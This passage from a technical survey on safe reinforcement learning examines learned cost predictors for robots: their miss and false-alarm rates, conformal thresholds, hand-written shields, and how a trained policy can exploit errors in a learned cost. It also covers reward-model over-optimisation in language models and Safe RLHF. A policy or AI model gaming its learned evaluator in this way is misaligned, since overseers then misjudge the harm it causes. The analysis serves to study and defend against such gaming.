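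The scene pairs show that the fault is in the encoder, because the frozen world model gave both scenes of a pair practically the same latent. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it missed the hazard in 19% of the pairs.

Without a filter, the planner achieved 72% of the goals within its reach, and it lost none of these with the separate encoder. The other two filters often stopped the ball short of the goal. Contact with the block ended 11% of the 150 runs without a filter and 1 to 3% of those with each filter, too few to rank the three filters. Contact with walls was more common with the separate encoder (6%) than with the other two (at most 1%), perhaps because a ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something.

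Lost information doesn't fully explain the refusal rates. When the same small classifier received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. Some latents are evidently easier for a small classifier to use, even when they contain no more information, so the scene pairs are better evidence of what each encoder kept.

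The separate encoder's lead may also come partly from its design, since it was a convolutional network and the other two were transformers. Joint training might have done better with more weight on the safety labels, but Mootz and colleagues report only one setting and one training run. The training labels were also incomplete, because they came from an earlier version that didn't count contact during the pushes. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

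*SafeDojo*'s cost head uses the first of the three designs, since it takes its latents from a world model that never received cost labels. These latents have 24,576 numbers, compared with 192 in the maze, and the world model has to produce detailed video from them, so they probably retain information about most obstacles. Pairs of scenes that differ only in the carton's position would show whether they do.

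### Errors when the information is there

Some predictors miss hazards even when they don't use images, so the cause can't be a camera or an image encoder. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train a policy called FOCAL on recorded data from simulated robots, using the simulator's state readings instead of images. FOCAL's hazard critic estimates the worst violation that would follow an action if the robot then acted as safely as possible. At each step, the policy proposes 16 actions, discards those the critic scores as unsafe, and executes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If all 16 are scored as unsafe, it executes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

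In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot. At each time step, the critic predicts whether the robot will avoid failure over a fixed number of future steps. It combines predictions from five networks, giving the most weight to the most pessimistic. They trained the critic on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground, adding pushes in both cases. They compared it with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls.

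Both papers call a miss a false positive. In the terms used here, the results are:

| Predictor | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL's hazard critic | Drone, running | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| FOCAL's hazard critic | Car, circling | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| FOCAL's hazard critic | Four-legged robot, circling | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Receding-horizon critic | Flat ground | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Receding-horizon critic | Uneven ground | 17.6% | 6.1% |
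| SafeFall | Flat ground | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| SafeFall | Uneven ground | 24.8% | 1.3% |

FOCAL's figures probably overstate the critic's own errors. Keswani and colleagues label a step unsafe if any violation occurs later in the run. The critic may correctly predict that a safe finish is still possible at step 10, but if the policy then causes a violation at step 190, step 10 counts as a miss. The figures may also come from different runs than the main results, which list an average cost of 0.00 for the circling car, although the car commits violations in this test of the critic. In two other tasks the robot committed no violations, so the critic could not miss any, but it still raised false alarms on 9% and 20% of steps.

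The receding-horizon critic missed fewer hazards than SafeFall but raised more than four times as many false alarms. A stricter threshold on SafeFall would also have reduced its misses, so the table doesn't show which predictor ranks danger better. On flat ground, the critic gave warning 30 steps (about 0.6 seconds) before a fall, compared with 12 steps for SafeFall. The critic's miss rate more than doubled on uneven ground, which its training did not include.

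These error rates also conflict with the accuracy Ju and colleagues report for the same critic, which is 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground. With error rates of 8.0% on unsafe cases and 7.4% on safe ones, accuracy would have to be at least 92%. All these figures cover the last five steps of each run, so a different choice of steps can't explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the exact percentages deserve little trust.

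### When hazards are rare

A predictor with much better figures would still cause trouble if hazards were rare. Suppose 1 action chunk in 1,000 is dangerous, and a cost head detects 95% of dangerous chunks and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 chunks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chunks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe chunks | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

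Of the 5,090 alarms, 4,995 (98%) are false. If a chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, the robot gets through 100,000 of them in about 11 hours and sounds an alarm every 8 seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold can achieve that, but it also causes more missed hazards.

This problem rarely appears in test data because hazards are so common there. In the maze data, where about 17% of actions are hazards, 79% of the same head's alarms would be real. If half of the chunks were dangerous, 95% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC are the same in all three cases.

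The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of hazards. If the head detects each hazard with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of catching five in a row is $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, which leaves a 23% chance of missing at least one. The chance of catching all 100 hazards in the table is 0.6%.

Misses with a common cause aren't independent. If the encoder can't represent glass, the head may miss every glass even if it detects every carton. Five encounters with the same glass would then result in five misses, however high the average detection rate. A robot that works in one kitchen will meet the same objects repeatedly, so a calculation that assumes independent misses can be far too optimistic for some homes and too pessimistic for others.

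Failures also become rarer during training as the policy improves, and the critic may lose its ability to recognize earlier ones. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. This preserves the critic's ability to recognize failures, but its scores need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities, because hazards are far rarer in real use than in these batches.

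### Thresholds with a promised miss rate

Conformal calibration, which Agrawal and colleagues used to set the margin for pictured hazards, can also set the threshold of a cost head. It works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ hazards that played no part in training, and compute the head's score for each.
2. Choose the acceptable miss rate $\delta$, and compute $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
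3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, and refuse every action that scores at or above it.

If the next hazard comes from the same source as the $n$ recorded ones, it then has a probability of at most $\delta$ of scoring below the threshold. Its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, and the filter misses it only if it takes one of the lowest $k$, which has a probability of $k/(n+1)$.

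For a miss rate of 1% and 99 recorded hazards, $k=\lfloor 0.01\times 100\rfloor=1$, so the threshold is the lowest of the 99 scores. With 98 hazards, $k$ is 0 and no score can serve as the threshold. A guaranteed miss rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 recorded hazards, and 0.1% requires 999. For a robot that handles glassware, someone has to cause those accidents or simulate them well enough that they can be treated as coming from the same source as real ones.

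The rule does not require a good head, so a poor one can meet the promised miss rate by refusing nearly every action. In the maze, the filter on the frozen world model refused 4% of safe actions at a promised miss rate of 20%, 30% at 2% and 67% at 0.2%. The filter with the separate encoder refused 4%, 16% and 28% at the same rates.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to the rice bottle. They recorded 50 spills and set the target at 12%, which makes the sixth-lowest score the threshold. The colour-only model had given some real spills a probability near zero, so its threshold was a predicted spill probability of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the model with touch. With a full bottle, each filter let 7 of 50 pours spill (14%), close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only filter allowed 18% of pours and the filter with touch allowed 60%. Calibration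 thus made the colour-only filter miss fewer spills but block more harmless pours, and the model still couldn't tell whether the bottle was full.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that a new hazard shuffled in with the recorded ones would be statistically indistinguishable from them. A new policy that leads to different kinds of hazards breaks this condition, as does an unfamiliar kitchen. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't yet extend to actions chosen by a planner. They also used only one hazard from each run, because neighbouring steps of the same accident don't count as separate hazards.

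The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over possible sets of recorded hazards. An engineer has only one set, and its lowest score may happen to be high. With 99 hazards and a guaranteed rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 2%. Recording more hazards narrows the range of likely miss rates.

The guarantee covers the overall mix of hazards in the recordings, not each kind separately. The filters missed 15% of the block hazards even though their overall miss rate stayed within the guaranteed 2%. An engineer could calibrate on block hazards alone, but a 2% guarantee would then need 49 of them, plus another 49 for each other kind of hazard. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that the labels leave out.

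### A written rule as a second check

A hand-written rule can also run alongside the learned predictor, as in the system by Zhong and colleagues, which uses a shield of geometric checks. In their tests, described earlier, the shield alone cut collisions from 18% of runs to 4%, while the learned ranking alone cut them to 9%. Adding the ranking to the shield lowered collisions by one more percentage point, which could easily be chance, but raised task success by seven points, which chance would produce only about 1% of the time. In this system, the written rule prevented most of the collisions, while the learned predictor mainly helped the robot finish its task. The comparison favours the shield, however, because collisions are the harm that geometric rules handle best.

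A second check helps most when it misses different hazards from the first. If the head and the shield each miss 5% of hazards independently, both miss the same one only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of missing at least one of five hazards falls from 23% to about 1%. If they always miss the same hazards, the shield adds nothing. In either case, the false alarms add up, and two checks that each refuse 5% of safe chunks will together refuse nearly 10% if those refusals are independent.

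Whether a shield's errors are independent of the learned cost's errors depends on their cause. A shield that measures the distance to a carton doesn't use the world model's latents, so it can detect a carton that the encoder discarded or the cost head scored wrongly. It can also enforce a minimum clearance, which guards against near misses that contact labels leave out.

Hazards that the camera doesn't show are harder to handle. AEGIS and KNOWS both find obstacles in camera images, so they also miss a carton hidden behind a box. The shield helps only if it has another source of information, but the rule can then be simple. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues labelled the wax as overheated whenever the average brightness of the infrared image passed a fixed limit. With an infrared camera on the robot, an engineer could use the same rule with a lower limit so that the robot lifts the pan before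 the wax overheats.

People who overlook a harm when writing the labels may well leave it out of the hand-written shield too. For example, a distance rule does not prevent soup from spilling out of a tilted bowl. An engineer who notices the problem can add a tilt limit without retraining anything, which is an advantage over a learned cost.

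## Training a policy against a learned cost

Held-out tests evaluate a cost predictor on actions chosen without using its predictions. During training, the policy chooses the actions, and it scores better when it picks ones whose cost the predictor underestimates. A predictor whose errors average zero in a test can therefore mostly underestimate the cost of the actions a trained policy takes.

### The lowest of 16 estimates

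Suppose a policy proposes 16 action chunks that all have a true cost of 0.30, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of 16 such errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate is on average about 0.12. That chunk appears to be well within a budget of 0.20, although its true cost exceeds it.

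| Candidates | Expected lowest estimate | True cost of the chosen chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Choosing the chunk with the lowest estimated cost does no harm in this example because every chunk is equally dangerous. If the true costs also varied around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest of 16 estimates would average 0.05 and that chunk's true cost would average about 0.175, so half of the apparent improvement would be real.

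The estimates cause harm when they are combined with a reward. Suppose there are 100 shortcuts past the carton, each with a true cost of 0.30, and a slower detour with a true cost of zero. About 16 of the shortcuts will have estimates below the budget of 0.20. A policy that maximises reward within the budget will take one of those 16 instead of the detour.

Training has an effect similar to picking from a list. A network makes the same error whenever it is given the same state and action, so if it underestimates the cost of a shortcut now, it will do so again at the next update unless it is retrained. Assuming independent errors is too pessimistic for similar chunks, since a network tends to make similar errors on them.

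### Gaps in a written rule

A policy can exploit a hand-written safety function too. For example, if the rule covers only the gripper, the policy can push the carton aside with the bowl. This gap in the rule is present in every training run, and an engineer can find it by reading the rule.

A network's errors depend on its training examples and its random starting weights, so two networks trained on the same labels can be wrong on different inputs. Researchers usually find these errors by training a policy against the network and measuring the policy's true cost. This makes them harder to find than gaps in a hand-written rule, though not necessarily more harmful. A network trained on labels from the gripper rule reproduces the rule's gap and adds errors of its own.

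### High accuracy and an unsafe policy

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, compared the accuracy of a learned safety score with the safety of the resulting policy. They used recorded runs of simulated robots and the following method:

1. A network learns a safety value for each state from pairs of short clips, each labelled only with which clip is safer.
2. Each run gets the average value of its states as its score.
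3. The method keeps the runs that score above a threshold.
4. A policy learns to imitate those runs.

A statistical test sets the threshold using 200 randomly chosen runs, each labelled as within budget or over it. Suppose there are 2,000 runs and the strictest threshold keeps 300, about 30 of which have labels. The method certifies the selection if four or fewer of those 30 are over budget, because that result would have a probability below 10% if more than a quarter of the 300 were over budget. If five or more are over budget, the method falls back on a cautious, uncertified selection. The certificate covers only the training data.

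The policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, and four of those 12 had a certificate. On the certified tasks, the policies earned less reward than policies that imitated every run: 1% less for one walking robot, 18% less for another, and 46% and 59% less on two navigation tasks. All the labels came from the benchmark's true cost, so the results don't reflect human labeling errors.

The score's accuracy was a poor guide to the policy's cost:

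| Task | Held-out accuracy | Policy's average cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.996 | 58.9 | 20 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.798 | 19.3 | 25 |

Accuracy here is the share of clip pairs that the network orders correctly. Each pair matches a clip from the lowest-cost quarter of the data with one from the highest-cost quarter, so the pairs are easier to order than most comparisons a policy depends on. The cost on Swimmer varied widely across the five training runs, with a 95% interval of ±62.

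Haroon and Fleming trace one weakness to the most extreme scores. Each comparison constrains only the sum of a clip's values, so values of 1, 1 and 1 for a three-step clip fit the labels as well as values of 3, 0 and 0. The researchers trained the network several times and compared the 1% of steps that each version scored highest. Two versions shared between 28 and 48 of these 50 steps, depending on the task. The results of a method that gives the top-scoring steps most of the weight therefore depend on the random start of training.

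Labeling every step didn't fix this. Networks trained on the true cost of each step shared only about 24 to 40 of their top 50, so a cost head trained on step labels could have the same weakness.

But the tail can't explain Swimmer, because the versions there shared about 47 of the 50 steps. The policy didn't exploit the score either, since it only imitated the selected runs. Imitation itself is the more likely cause. Only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, and a policy that imitated only truly safe runs also went over budget, with an average cost of 37. A policy trained on a larger selection averaged 15. Swimmer therefore shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a safe policy, but it isn't an example of a policy optimising against predictor error.

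### Learners that go looking for reward

Another experiment by Haroon and Fleming comes closer to that problem. They trained the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which learns to produce actions that match a requested reward and cost, on the selected runs. Requesting a high reward steers it toward the most rewarding runs in the data, including unsafe ones that the score failed to exclude.

With selections certified to be at most 25% unsafe, CDT stayed within budget on all 12 it was tested on. With a limit of 40%, it did so on 14 of 24, while plain imitation did so on 22 of the same 24. Imitation averages over the data, so a minority of unsafe runs has less influence on it. One navigation task with a budget of 25 shows the pattern and the price:

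| CDT's training data | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 36.8 | 20.2 |
| Selection certified at 40% | 41.5 | 18.6 |
| Selection certified at 25% | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The looser filter may have made CDT slightly less safe than no filter, though the difference is well within the uncertainty. The stricter filter clearly made CDT safe but reduced its reward by about three quarters.

Selecting for reward had a similar effect in another test, with a hopping robot, where the set of selected runs was too contaminated to certify. When the policy imitated only the more rewarding half of those runs, its average cost reached 82 against a budget of 20.

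### What exponential weights do to an error

Many methods that learn from recorded data imitate each action with weight $e^{\hat A/\tau}$, where $\hat A$ estimates the action's advantage (how much better it is than the typical action in that state). The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight rises with $\hat A$. If a safety critic supplies the estimate and underestimates an action's danger, that action gets too much weight.

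Keswani and colleagues calculated the effect of errors on this weight. Let $w$ be the correct weight, and let the error in $\hat A$ be normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across training runs of the critic. The variance of the weight is

$$w^2\,e^{2\mu/\tau+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\Big(e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2}-1\Big).$$

For a correct weight of 1 and errors that average zero, this gives:

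| $\sigma/\tau$ | Average weight | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 2,926 |

Doubling the error from 1 to 2 multiplies the variance by more than 600. A few badly overrated actions can then dominate the update.

FOCAL instead moves each action a short way along the critic's slope, toward more reward if the state looks safe and toward less danger if it doesn't. FOCAL proves an upper bound on the variance of this update that is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling the error $\sigma$ quadruples the bound.

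The theorem makes the comparison look more one-sided than it is, because it assumes the weights have no upper limit. Practical programs cap them, which bounds the variance but gives all capped actions the same weight. The theorem also describes the noise in a single update, not where the policy ends up after many. Following a critic's slope can lead a policy to actions outside the recorded data, where the critic is least reliable. FOCAL limits this by penalizing the policy for straying from the recorded action.

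Keswani and colleagues also ran a version of FOCAL with capped exponential weights. Its cost rose above the limit at several points in training, while the standard version's cost stayed below it. This fits the theorem, but the result comes from only two tasks with three training runs each.

Haroon and Fleming found that exponential weighting can fail even with exact costs, so predictor error doesn't fully explain such failures. With the true cost of each step, a simulated running robot averaged a cost of 235 against a budget of 20. With the learned value, its cost was about 0, though its reward fell by 80%. Unlike the true cost, the learned value also penalizes the states that lead up to a violation. A learned cost can therefore be safer to train against than the exact rule, for the same reason that a wider margin helped in AutoCost.

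### A predicted cost below the budget

*SafeDojo* trains its policy against a learned cost. For the selected checkpoint, it reports a mean predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2, but warns that this result doesn't establish that the policy meets its safety constraint in deployment.

The cost head both trained the policy and produced the 0.101 figure, so the figure would be too low if training had led the policy to actions whose cost the head underestimates. Errors in the world model, which generates the frames and latents, could also lower the figure.

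The predicted cost of 0.101 is also not a collision rate, because it averages the 16 riskiest steps of a run. Even with a perfect cost head, an average of 0.10 could mean that one run in ten touches the obstacle for 16 steps, or that eight runs in ten touch it for two. In the simulator, the policy's task success rate on the bowl task was 16 percentage points higher than its safe success rate, so at least 16% of runs involved a collision, which is compatible with the predicted cost.

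The small number of training updates should help limit exploitation of the learned cost. Averaging the 16 highest probabilities also favours steps whose risk the head overestimates, which pushes the cost up. However, *SafeDojo* sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy to zero, so nothing directly limits the total change in the policy.

A fair check would be to run the trained policy in the simulator, compute the same 16-step average from the actual contacts, and compare it with the head's prediction for those runs. A gap that grew during training would be direct evidence that the policy was exploiting errors in the head's predictions.

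### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for the reward models that score a language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For choosing the best of $n$ answers, the gold score roughly followed

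$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and further optimisation lowers it.

Safe RLHF trains against a learned cost as well as a learned reward, so the predicted harm could keep falling while the actual harm levelled off or rose. No direct test of this for a safety cost model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The results for reward models make the problem plausible, but they don't show how soon it would start or how large it would be.

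### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

A common way to keep a policy from exploiting errors in a learned cost is to assume that unfamiliar actions are dangerous. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues did this in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020). Their training raises the critic's estimate of danger for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the data. This tends to remove the advantage of actions that look safe only because of an error. They reported fewer failures during training than with earlier methods, and competitive task performance.

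*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to both cost and reward. The method first scores each recorded state and action by the worst discounted cost in the steps that follow. A generative model then produces new actions, partly by adding small random changes, and a classifier picks out those that look unsafe or unlike the data. For these actions, training raises the estimated cost and lowers the estimated reward.

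However, these scores depend on what the policy did next, as a critic's output does, so the method can overestimate the danger of a position where the recorded policy could still have braked.

Pessimism can make a policy nearly useless. CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning), an earlier method that penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions, shows how badly this can go in the tests by Haroon and Fleming:

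| Task | Reward, imitating all runs | Reward, CPQ | Cost, CPQ | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,698 | 33 | 6 | 20 |
| Ant | 2,876 | −3,000 | 0 | 20 |
| PointGoal1 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 11.6 | 25 |
| CarButton2 | −4.1 | 9.0 | 460 | 25 |

CPQ worked well on PointGoal1, but on the first two tasks it stayed within the budget but did nothing useful, and on CarButton2 it went far over budget. In separate tests by Keswani and colleagues, CPQ met the cost limit on all nine driving tasks, but its average reward was −0.06, on a scale where 0 is the lowest reward in the recorded data and 1 is the highest. Plain imitation averaged 0.40 but exceeded the limit on every task.

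### Ensembles and adaptive penalties

Uncertainty-aware filters compare several networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. FOCAL trains two hazard critics and uses the higher estimate, which can counter underestimates directly. In the example with 16 chunks, if the two critics' errors were independent, the lowest of the 16 combined estimates would average about 0.215 instead of 0.12, so the chosen chunk's estimate would usually be slightly over the budget of 0.20.

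This caution makes the filter reject some safe chunks. A safe chunk with a true cost of 0.15 would get an average estimate of 0.206, so the filter would reject it more often than not. As with those filters, the benefit disappears if the networks all make the same mistake.

FOCAL met the cost limit on all 26 benchmark tasks, despite its hazard critic's misses described earlier. Its average reward was lower than plain imitation's, at 0.47 versus 0.49 on one group of tasks, 0.54 versus 0.72 on another and 0.35 versus 0.40 on the driving tasks. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the second critic's contribution.

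Keswani and colleagues also varied the number of candidate actions on five tasks. Going from 1 candidate to 64 lowered the cost from 0.50 to 0.31 of the limit on one task and from 0.40 to 0 on another, and the cost stayed at 0 on the other three. If FOCAL were exploiting errors in its hazard critic, more candidates should have raised the cost. The candidates all come from a policy trained to stay close to the data, which probably leaves few extreme errors to exploit. Reward was slightly lower with 64 candidates than with 16 on all five tasks, which could be due to errors in the reward critic or to noise.

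CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), which Ma, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the amount of caution during training. It adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a),\qquad \kappa\leftarrow\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-d).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, $u$ is the uncertainty of the learned world model, $J_c$ is the cost measured in the real environment, $d$ is the budget, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. If a chunk has a predicted cost of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.10, $\kappa=1$ raises its cost to 0.22. If the measured cost is 0.30 and the budget is 0.20, $\kappa$ rises, which increases the penalty on unfamiliar actions. If the measured cost stays under budget, $\kappa$ falls.

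*SafeDojo*'s Lagrange multiplier follows a similar rule but uses the predicted cost. If the cost head underestimates danger everywhere, the multiplier falls when it should rise. CAP avoids this by using the measured cost, but the measurements can include real violations. CAP can also lose reward while $\kappa$ is high, because the agent then avoids unfamiliar actions that are safe. Ma, Shen and colleagues reported that CAP had fewer violations than earlier methods and used less training data.

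### Labels for the new policy's actions

The most direct remedy is to run the new policy, label what it does, and retrain the predictor. If the predictor estimated a cost of 0.12 for the chunk and a labeler finds that the true cost is 0.30, retraining can teach the predictor that this shortcut is dangerous. The policy may then shift to another action whose cost is underestimated, so the process usually takes several rounds.

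Dai and colleagues trained their language model in three rounds of Safe RLHF and collected new human judgments of the latest model's answers between rounds. They also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so their results don't show how much the new judgments alone helped.

Retraining the cost predictor on new labels doesn't have to reduce task performance, because the labels can correct false alarms as well as misses. It does require more labelling and, for a physical robot, may lead to more accidents. *SafeDojo* avoids both by training its cost head only once, so the head is never trained on labels for the actions that the improved policy tends to take. Collecting new labels in its simulator after every few updates would do no physical damage.
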